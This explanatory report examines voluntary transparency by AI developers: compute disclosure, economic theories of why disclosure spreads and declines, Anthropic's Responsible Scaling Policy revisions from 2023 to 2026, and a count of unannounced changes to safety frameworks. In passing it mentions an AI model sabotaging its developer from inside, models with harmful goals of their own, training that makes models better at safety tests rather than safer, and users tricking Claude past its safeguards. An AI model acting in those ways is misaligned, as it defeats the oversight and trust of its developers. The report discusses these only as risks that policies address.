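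Companies have become most secretive about what goes into a model. Several disclosed how much computing power they used for training for the first time in 2024, but in 2025 only IBM and Writer gave a figure. About half of the companies described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier years.

Google says it withholds computing figures because competitors could combine them with other details to work out its methods, and that this could also help attackers. The argument is stronger for a full description of a model than for a single computing total. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies already calculate this total for regulators. Publishing it would help outsiders judge whether progress comes mainly from more computing power, which takes years to build, or from better methods, which can spread much faster.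 No company had reported the total for any of the leading models on a timeline she published in December 2026, and almost none of the models from the past year had even an outside estimate.

Companies have meanwhile published more about how people use their models and what goes wrong. Anthropic has released an analysis of a million conversations with its model, Claude, and studies of the work people do with it. OpenAI added a document on sensitive conversations, including those about mental health, to its GPT-5 system card. One study found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about those protections by the end of 2024. In the later 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft.

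This kind of disclosure grew further in 2026. Leading developers now publish long system cards, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. In September, Anthropic published its latest report on people it had caught misusing its models. The cases included a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, welcome such detail but want companies to decide first who will use a report and for what. Both have ties to the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on the subject.

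Outside evaluators have also begun to publish. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, released a report in May on the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, says the report took several months to produce and involved many parties.

Longer reports can still be hard to check. Cotra, who ran that process, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that somebody could prove or disprove. They publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but a reader can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or just better at those tests. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that four of the 13 companies published risk test results when they released their models, and that only IBM supplied the code and prompts an outsider would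 need to repeat the tests.

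## Why voluntary disclosure spreads and then declines

Reports on government data requests spread quickly after the Snowden disclosures, and some AI developers have since withheld details about their models that they once published. At least eight explanations could account for why companies start publishing information voluntarily and later publish less. Several can be true at once, but they predict different patterns, so evidence from a particular case can rule some out.

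### Who pays for disclosure and who benefits

Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) argue in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that disclosure costs a few organisations money and can embarrass them, while its benefits are spread across many consumers, investors or workers, who each gain a little and seldom organise. Companies therefore have more reason to fight a disclosure rule than the public has to defend it. Lawmakers also tend to create such rules in a crisis, and support fades once the crisis passes.

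On this account, a system lasts only if someone with influence gains from improving it. That might be an organised group of users, an intermediary such as a newspaper that interprets the figures for others, or some of the disclosing companies themselves. Fung and colleagues call a system sustainable if, over time, it covers more of the problem, becomes more accurate and is used more.

US financial disclosure is an example of a requirement that started narrow and widened after crises. Congress created it in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, but business opposition limited its scope. Until 1963, companies did not even have to reveal which accounting methods they used. In the 1960s, conglomerates bought other companies and used accounting that hid the full cost, which made their earnings appear to grow immediately. When their share prices collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission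 (SEC) made companies publish figures for each product line. More requirements followed the bribery scandals of the 1970s and the collapse of the energy trader Enron in 2001. Pension funds and other large investors kept pressing for better figures because they had money at stake.

Financial reporting by labour unions, by contrast, hardly changed for four decades after Congress required it in 1959, following Senate hearings on corruption. Each level of a union reported separately, which made it hard for members to connect their local branch's accounts with the national union's. Reports often ran to more than a hundred pages, and until 2000 anyone who wanted one had to visit a government office or order a copy by post. Union leaders had no reason to want more disclosure, and few unions had an internal opposition strong enough to demand it. When the Bush administration demanded more detail in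 2003, the support came from non-union businesses, and some critics saw the change as an attempt to hinder unions.

Both systems are mandatory, as are all 15 US policies in *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), a chapter in which the same team extended the argument. The law kept unions filing for 40 years even though almost nobody used the reports. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop as soon as the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, without lobbying for a change in the law. Voluntary systems should therefore shrink under the same imbalance that makes mandatory ones stagnate, though none of the team's cases test this.

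### The unravelling argument

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. The best company discloses to stand apart from the rest. Customers then think less of the companies that are still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on it.

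Suppose five firms sell products worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to a buyer. Buyers know these values but can't tell which firm is which unless a firm discloses, so they pay each silent firm the average value of all the silent firms. If disclosure is free, the firm worth 50 gains by disclosing. That lowers the average for the rest, so the firm worth 40 then gains by disclosing too, and so on until only the worst firm is silent and buyers can work out that it is worth 10. If disclosure costs 12, only the firms worth 40 and 50 disclose, because the firm worth 30 would be left with 18 after disclosing but gets 20 by staying silent.

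| Step | Firms still silent | What a silent firm gets | What the best of them gets by disclosing | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50 − 12 = 38 | Disclose |
| 2 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 − 12 = 28 | Disclose |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 − 12 = 18 | Stay silent |

Now suppose half the buyers stop reading disclosures and pay every firm 30, the average of all five. If the firm at 40 discloses, it gets 40 from buyers who still read disclosures and 30 from the rest, an average of 35, or 23 after the cost of disclosing. If it stays silent, the readers pay 25 and the rest pay 30, an average of 27.5, so it stops disclosing. The firm at 50 would then get 28 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so it stops too.

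Firms can stop disclosing because fewer buyers read the disclosures or because disclosure costs more, and in either case the firm with the weaker figures stops first. The firm at 40 would stop once fewer than 80% of buyers were reading, and the firm at 50 once fewer than 60% were. With every buyer still reading, the firm at 40 would stop if disclosure cost more than 15, and the firm at 50 if it cost more than 20.

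Real markets often lack the conditions the argument depends on. Buyers have to agree on what counts as good quality, notice which firms are silent and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. Players with private information revealed it only when it was favourable, but many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

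Dranove and Jin give further reasons why sellers stay silent. A seller with good results today may worry about having to publish worse ones later. A whole industry can also stay silent. Cigarette makers did so about long-term harm, because even the maker of a less harmful cigarette would lose sales if people learned how dangerous smoking was.

Unravelling doesn't explain reports on government data requests well, because a high count may only mean that a company has many customers. It explains AI disclosure a little better, since business customers may reward companies such as IBM and Writer for being open.

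### Six other explanations

A company that is unsure what customers or officials will expect can copy the market leader. Furl's *Transparency reports as CSR reports* summarises a study by Reid, Ringel and Pendleton of reports that 88 technology and telecom companies produced in 2021. The summary describes smaller companies aligning with norms set by leaders such as Google, Apple and Microsoft. The study examined the content of the reports, so it is better evidence of how companies present themselves than of why they started reporting.

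Companies may also publish information to head off a law or to influence one. In 2002, when investors were increasingly worried about the accuracy of company accounts, Coca-Cola announced that it would start counting executives' stock options as an expense. This lowered its reported profit, but it gave the company an advantage with those investors and a reason to want the same rule for everyone. Other companies followed, and in 2006 the SEC decided to require full disclosure of executive pay.

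The remaining explanations are mainly about why disclosure declines. A company may stop publishing figures that someone could use to sue it. It may want to keep details from competitors, which is one reason Google gives for withholding how much computing power its models take. A new owner may end the reports of a company it buys, as Charter did after buying Time Warner Cable. Mandatory reports may also replace voluntary ones. Meta postponed some of its figures on government requests when it changed its reporting schedule to fit European rules.

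| Explanation | When reports should spread | What a decline should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs, scattered benefits | After a crisis, or when organised users demand them | Slow neglect as attention fades |
| Unravelling | When readers treat silence as bad news | Companies with weaker figures leave first |
| Imitation | In a burst after a market leader starts | Another burst after leaders stop |
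| Heading off regulation | When a law looks likely | Reports fade once the threat has passed |
| Legal exposure | While publishing carries little legal risk | Many companies drop the risky figures soon after a court ruling or a change of government |
| Commercial secrecy | While the details are of little use to competitors | Technical details go and harmless ones stay |
| Change of ownership | No prediction | One company stops soon after a sale |
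| Displacement | No prediction | Companies stop when a related mandatory report begins |

Crisis and imitation could both explain the surge in government-request reports after 2013, and their effects are hard to separate because the Snowden disclosures affected the whole industry at once. Secrecy could explain much of what AI developers have withheld, such as the size of their training data, but it does not explain why Meta stopped publishing a list of behaviours it restricted.

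### Workforce diversity reports, 2014 to 2026

Diversity reports show what share of a company's staff are women and what share belong to each racial and ethnic group. They offer a further test because many companies started and stopped publishing them at known times.

The reports spread quickly. In 2011, 20 technology companies, including Facebook and Amazon, refused to give CNN such figures, according to Gazetteer SF's *DEI is dead in the water after Amazon, Meta decisions*. Google published its first report in 2014, Facebook followed about a month later, and Amazon published its own that October, a month after the civil rights activist Jesse Jackson pressured it. This looks like imitation, reinforced by an organised campaign. If unravelling had driven the spread, the company with the best figures would have gone first, but women made up 29% of Google's US staff that year and about 31% of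 Facebook's. The gap is small, though, and the two figures may not cover comparable groups of staff.

In 2025 Google and Microsoft skipped their diversity reports while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia published theirs, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). UnHerd (2025) also lists Meta among the companies that had stopped publishing them. Microsoft told ESG Dive that it was switching to stories, videos and "insights", which it considered more accessible. These formats can't replace the reports for anyone who wants to compare figures from year to year.

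Early that year, Meta's spokesperson had told Gazetteer SF that future reports depended on "the legal & policy landscape". The Supreme Court had ruled against affirmative action in college admissions in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration issued orders against diversity programmes and told agencies to investigate private ones. The administration and conservative advocates also used companies' published figures to argue that the companies discriminated in favour of women and minorities, according to PBS's *Federal civil rights agency moves to stop requiring demographic data collection*.

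Companies in other industries pulled back too. The figures below come from *DEI in Transition* (Jones and Marchis-Mouren, 2025), written for the Conference Board, a business research group; HR Dive's account of the same research; and Fox News' *Big business pulls back from LGBTQ corporate rankings in dramatic one-year slide*. The Corporate Equality Index is the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's rating of companies' policies on LGBTQ staff.

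| What companies disclosed | Group of US companies | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women in management | S&P 500 | 71.2% of companies (2024) | 55.1% (2025) | HR Dive |
| Number of women on the board | S&P 500 | 90.5% (2024) | 60.4% (2025) | HR Dive |
| Any information on the board's racial diversity | Russell 3000 | 85.9% (2024) | 45.3% (2025) | HR Dive |
| Answers for the Corporate Equality Index | Fortune 500 | 377 companies (2025) | 131 (2026) | Fox News |
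| A board committee that oversees diversity | Russell 3000 | 136 (2024) | 246 (2025) | Jones and Marchis-Mouren |

When Google, Microsoft and Meta stopped publishing their voluntary reports in 2025, nobody had bought the companies and no new mandatory public report had replaced the voluntary ones, so neither explains the decision. Secrecy is also an unlikely reason, because competitors had been able to read the figures for a decade.

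The reports had not become harder to produce either. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that since 1966, employers with at least 100 staff have had to file most of these numbers each year with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The agency cannot publish an individual company's form, known as the EEO-1, but the company can. PBS reports that 24 of the S&P 100 companies stopped publishing theirs in 2025. Jones and Marchis-Mouren found that companies were still collecting the data they no longer published.

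Legal exposure is the explanation that fits the decline best. Many companies withdrew within about a year of a change in government policy, and Meta had named law and policy as the deciding factor before its report failed to appear. The last row of the table also supports this explanation, because it shows a rise in companies naming the board committee responsible for the subject. They would have had little reason to start doing so if they had merely lost interest or readers. Naming a committee can help a company show that it manages its legal risks, whereas a critic could cite the company's figures on women in management in a lawsuit. However, the comparison covers only one year.

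Legal risk alone explains some of the evidence less well. It should have made companies quickest to drop figures on race, as they were for board members. In workforce disclosures, however, the biggest reductions were in figures on women in management and in the overall workforce, while disclosure of minorities' share of the overall workforce held steady. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia also published figures in 2025 under the same laws, although Governance Intelligence's *NVIDIA joins wave of firms reducing DEI disclosures in annual filings* reports that the word "diversity" no longer appears in the staff section of Nvidia's 2026 annual report.

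Demand from investors weakened at the same time. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest investors, dropped their formal board diversity targets, and the leading firms that advise shareholders how to vote relaxed or paused their policies on it. In December 2024 a federal appeals court also struck down the Nasdaq stock exchange's board diversity rule, which probably accounts for part of the fall in board figures. In terms of the five-firm example, disclosure had greater drawbacks for firms just as some investors lost interest in it, and we cannot tell from these figures how much each change contributed.

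Fung and colleagues' argument also leaves part of the decline unexplained. Diversity reports had organised users that kept asking for data, such as the Human Rights Campaign Foundation and the shareholder campaign group As You Sow. In its *Workplace Equity Report*, As You Sow asks companies for hiring, promotion and retention rates and at least two years of EEO-1 forms. But these groups' opponents were also organised and read the same figures. One side criticised companies for a low share of women, while the other accused them of discrimination for trying to raise it. The unravelling argument doesn't fit this case well either, because it assumes that everyone agrees on which figures are good.

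In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the mandatory filing itself, calling it an unjustified burden. That summer, Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* described the timing of any final rule as uncertain. The proposal came too late to explain the 2025 decline, but it could worsen it. Companies that want to publish can now reuse figures they must compile anyway. Without the requirement, they would have to choose to collect the figures as well as release them.

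### Electrical safety testing, a voluntary system that grew

In 1894 an association of American fire insurers, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, set up a bureau to test electrical devices for a fee and report on their safety. Testing was voluntary, but good results helped makers stand out from inferior competitors. The bureau grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark now appears on electrical goods around the world. Dranove and Jin describe its early history but do not measure its growth. It is hard to know how much of that growth was voluntary, because some buyers and local rules came to require tested products.

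The case fits Fung and colleagues' argument well. Insurers pay when faulty wiring burns down a building, so they were organised users with a clear reason to care about the results, and the makers of safe products also gained. The case fits unravelling better than diversity reports do, because nearly everyone agrees that a device should not start fires. A test result covers a particular product, so a maker that publishes one does not commit itself to releasing new figures every year, good or bad.

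But testers that companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as Common Criteria laboratories did. Dranove and Jin note the same problem with bond rating agencies and with car emissions tests, where an inspector can attract customers by becoming known for easy passes. Many local motor vehicle departments therefore test the inspectors anonymously.

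## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It was the first AI company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and eleven others had followed by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the general promise, arguing that the world could become less safe if one company paused while its rivals carried on.

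Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and had published nine versions by November 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A promise to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A wider exception, for when rivals lack equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
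| 2.2 | May 2025 | A security standard that covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; new risk reports and roadmaps |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for an outside trust over external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

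### The original promise

Anthropic (2023) built the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger protection. The aim was to prevent catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Abilities of the model | What Anthropic had to do |
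|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2, in 2023) | Train models to refuse harmful requests, publish model cards and guard against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act alone | Make theft unlikely by criminals and expensive for states; release a model only if expert testers cannot get dangerous help from it |
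| ASL-4 and above | No definition yet | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety rules for their level. It would test a model every three months and each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. The tests had a safety margin, so that a model would trigger them before it became dangerous. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. It could resume only if the test proved too cautious or once the security was in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

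The policy already let Anthropic loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by building AI recklessly, but not because of ordinary competition. "Just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk", Anthropic wrote in a footnote, did not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

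### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote widened the exception. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Sixteen months later, Anthropic gave up the general promise for much the same reason, so a careful reader of the footnote in 2024 could have predicted that the company would do this in a race.

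Anthropic also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round three days after the three-month deadline.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop theft of a model's weights, the files needed to run it. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the standard covered most risks from employees and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, version 2.2 (2025) also excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. About a week later, Anthropic put the standard into effect for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

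Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave two reasons. First, the ASL-3 threshold for weapons was about large numbers of amateurs getting help from an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get it by tricking Claude into ignoring its safeguards than by using a stolen model. Second, for models that could do a junior researcher's job, the main danger was that the model would sabotage Anthropic from inside, which would not require theft.

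Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, but Greenblatt suspected a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company through an employee's account, so a gap in protection against insiders can also let in outsiders. A stolen model that could do AI research would also help less careful developers. Greenblatt thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had been breaking its policy before the change, but listed ways it might have complied, such as temporary security measures. He also considered most other companies' policies worse.

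One reader defended the timing by arguing that a company learns more about a danger as the danger gets closer, and may reasonably conclude that less protection is needed. Greenblatt replied that outsiders need time to object before a change takes effect. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Anthropic's two reasons were general arguments that it could have published months earlier. The revision weakened the standard by narrowing its scope, but Anthropic disclosed the change by logging it and publishing a redline, a marked-up copy showing the new wording.

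### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic kept its existing protections and still promises at least ASL-3 safeguards against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. It weakened the rules for more capable models. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed security strong enough to stop theft by states. In version 3.0, that level of security is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such models is to research better security, keep central records of its AI development and test Claude's behaviour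 more closely.

Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold, for a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals of their own to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It did some of this work anyway, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 along with the announcement, but it no longer had to show that such a risk was acceptable.

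Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams.

| Rivals | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will have a highly capable model soon | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
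| Some have one or soon will, and all of these have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one has weak safeguards | No delay |

Anthropic's policy does not list the last situation, which is what remains when neither promise applies. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in this situation. It also promises to make "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at similar cost, but this promise does not require a delay.

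In place of the general promise, Anthropic added more disclosure:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as "hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security.
- A risk report, every three to six months, has to explain how dangerous Anthropic considers its models and why it went ahead with them. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks.
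- Outside reviewers must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete copy and publish their comments.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

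### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

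In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) described other hopes that had failed. It had expected companies and governments to agree that the danger was real once a model crossed a threshold. But its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such studies ended.

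Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. The strictest security level in a study by the research organisation RAND was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one could force a costly pause.

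Many people had taken the promise as binding, and some complained that Anthropic had made it look firmer than it was. They objected that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, so a promise the company drops once it sees the expense coming never constrained it. The 2023 text supports the critics, because in it Anthropic refused to treat rivals' conduct as an excuse and promised to keep enough money for a pause.

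But the policy did constrain Anthropic in some ways. The company says the ASL-3 rules pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. It put these into effect in 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. The policy seems to have worked while Anthropic could comply at such a cost, but it failed to constrain the company once Anthropic came to believe that it could lose its place among the leading developers by complying.

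Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an open withdrawal to a promise that the company would break or use its exception to avoid. But they say a real pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to act. They think a risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable but goes ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without disclosing more in return.

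Another weakness of the competition argument is that every developer can use it. If each company will stop only when all the others are safe, none has to go first. Anthropic's conditional promises could help break this deadlock, but only if companies can check one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so. A single secretive rival could keep the second promise from applying. Williams and Freund conclude that a company that believes the competition argument should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

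### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic published four more versions in less than five months, some stricter and some looser. In April it added that it could still pause in situations the policy did not cover. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said it "would strongly consider" doing so. This adds little, because any company is free to pause.

The change later in April strengthened external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request a review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Before that, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the reviewers.

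In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a risk report. But it also stopped promising an unredacted copy to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises one to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share widely. The change still weakens a check, because Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

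Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated research twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 has two tests, and meeting either is enough:

- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The trend must also look likely to lead to even faster progress.

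Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, a year would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The new baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research.

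The July revision also ruled out counting the threshold as crossed when AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much, so that the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That reason is coherent, but the change makes the threshold harder to meet.

### How the risk reports worked in 2026

The first risk report came out with version 3.0. METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed the report's section on automated research, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

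Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August. It raised its ratings for two of four kinds of risk, though neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are part of the ASL-3 protection that it promises unconditionally. Its practice had therefore fallen short of its written commitment, and the public learned of this from a report that the old policy had not required. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was revealing a lot that it did not have to, provided it was not leaving out the worst.

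The public version was less informative on automated research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also said AI had sped up its research considerably, but to less than twice the normal pace. METR also read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under twice the normal pace, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

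On 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the risk report, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had narrowed its definition of that threshold only a week before 15 July. No public evidence shows that the narrower wording affected Anthropic's judgement in August, but a company that sets, revises and applies its own threshold will always face that suspicion.

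A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR, AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They measure something slightly different from the August estimate, which compared research with AI help to research without it.

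Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, so competition now limits what the public can learn as well as what Anthropic promises. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

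In the same week, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had probably already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because expecting progress to double is enough to meet the threshold. METR's findings may have influenced the decision, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

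The next risk report that covers a highly capable model will need an outside review if Anthropic redacts it heavily. Version 2.2 had its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which used a different baseline. At that threshold, Anthropic would have needed security against theft by states, unless it invoked the exception for careless rivals. The current version sets no minimum beyond the existing ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards, and it decides for itself whether either condition is met.

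## How twelve AI developers revised their safety frameworks

AI developers clearly identify only about a third of the changes to their safety frameworks in their own accounts of them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its general promise to pause, but did not mention 27 other changes it made to its commitments in the same revision. Most changes developers have made to existing commitments have weakened those commitments. OpenAI tightened its rules in the second half of 2026, after a serious security incident, but it announced the new rules in posts on its website instead of in a new version of its framework.

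### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had each published only one version, so the results cover the other seven. Anthropic had nine versions, xAI had five and Google DeepMind had four. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver had two each.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions in full. Most of the pairs left out were smaller Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a redline. Any statement in which a company takes on a practice counts as a commitment, whether its verb is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". The comparisons covered 710 commitments, including 173 that first appeared in the later version of a pair.

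Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or an announcement, and gave it one of three labels:

- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all.

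The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which counts the partly announced ones as unannounced, is therefore (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which counts only the 27, is 27 ÷ 86, or 0.31.

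The removal of the general promise to pause counts as an announced change. A change to the testing schedule counts as partly announced, because Anthropic described a new schedule of risk reports but did not mention that growth in effective compute no longer triggered a full assessment. One of the silent changes ended a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's account of the revision to version 3.0 was incomplete, although it ran to more than 14,000 words. Redlines show changes more completely. For the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, Anthropic's redline marked all five material changes, while its change log and version history left two of them unclear. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

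### More weakening than strengthening

The table gives Zhu's counts for each revision. The first column of numbers includes commitments that a company removed or relocated.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
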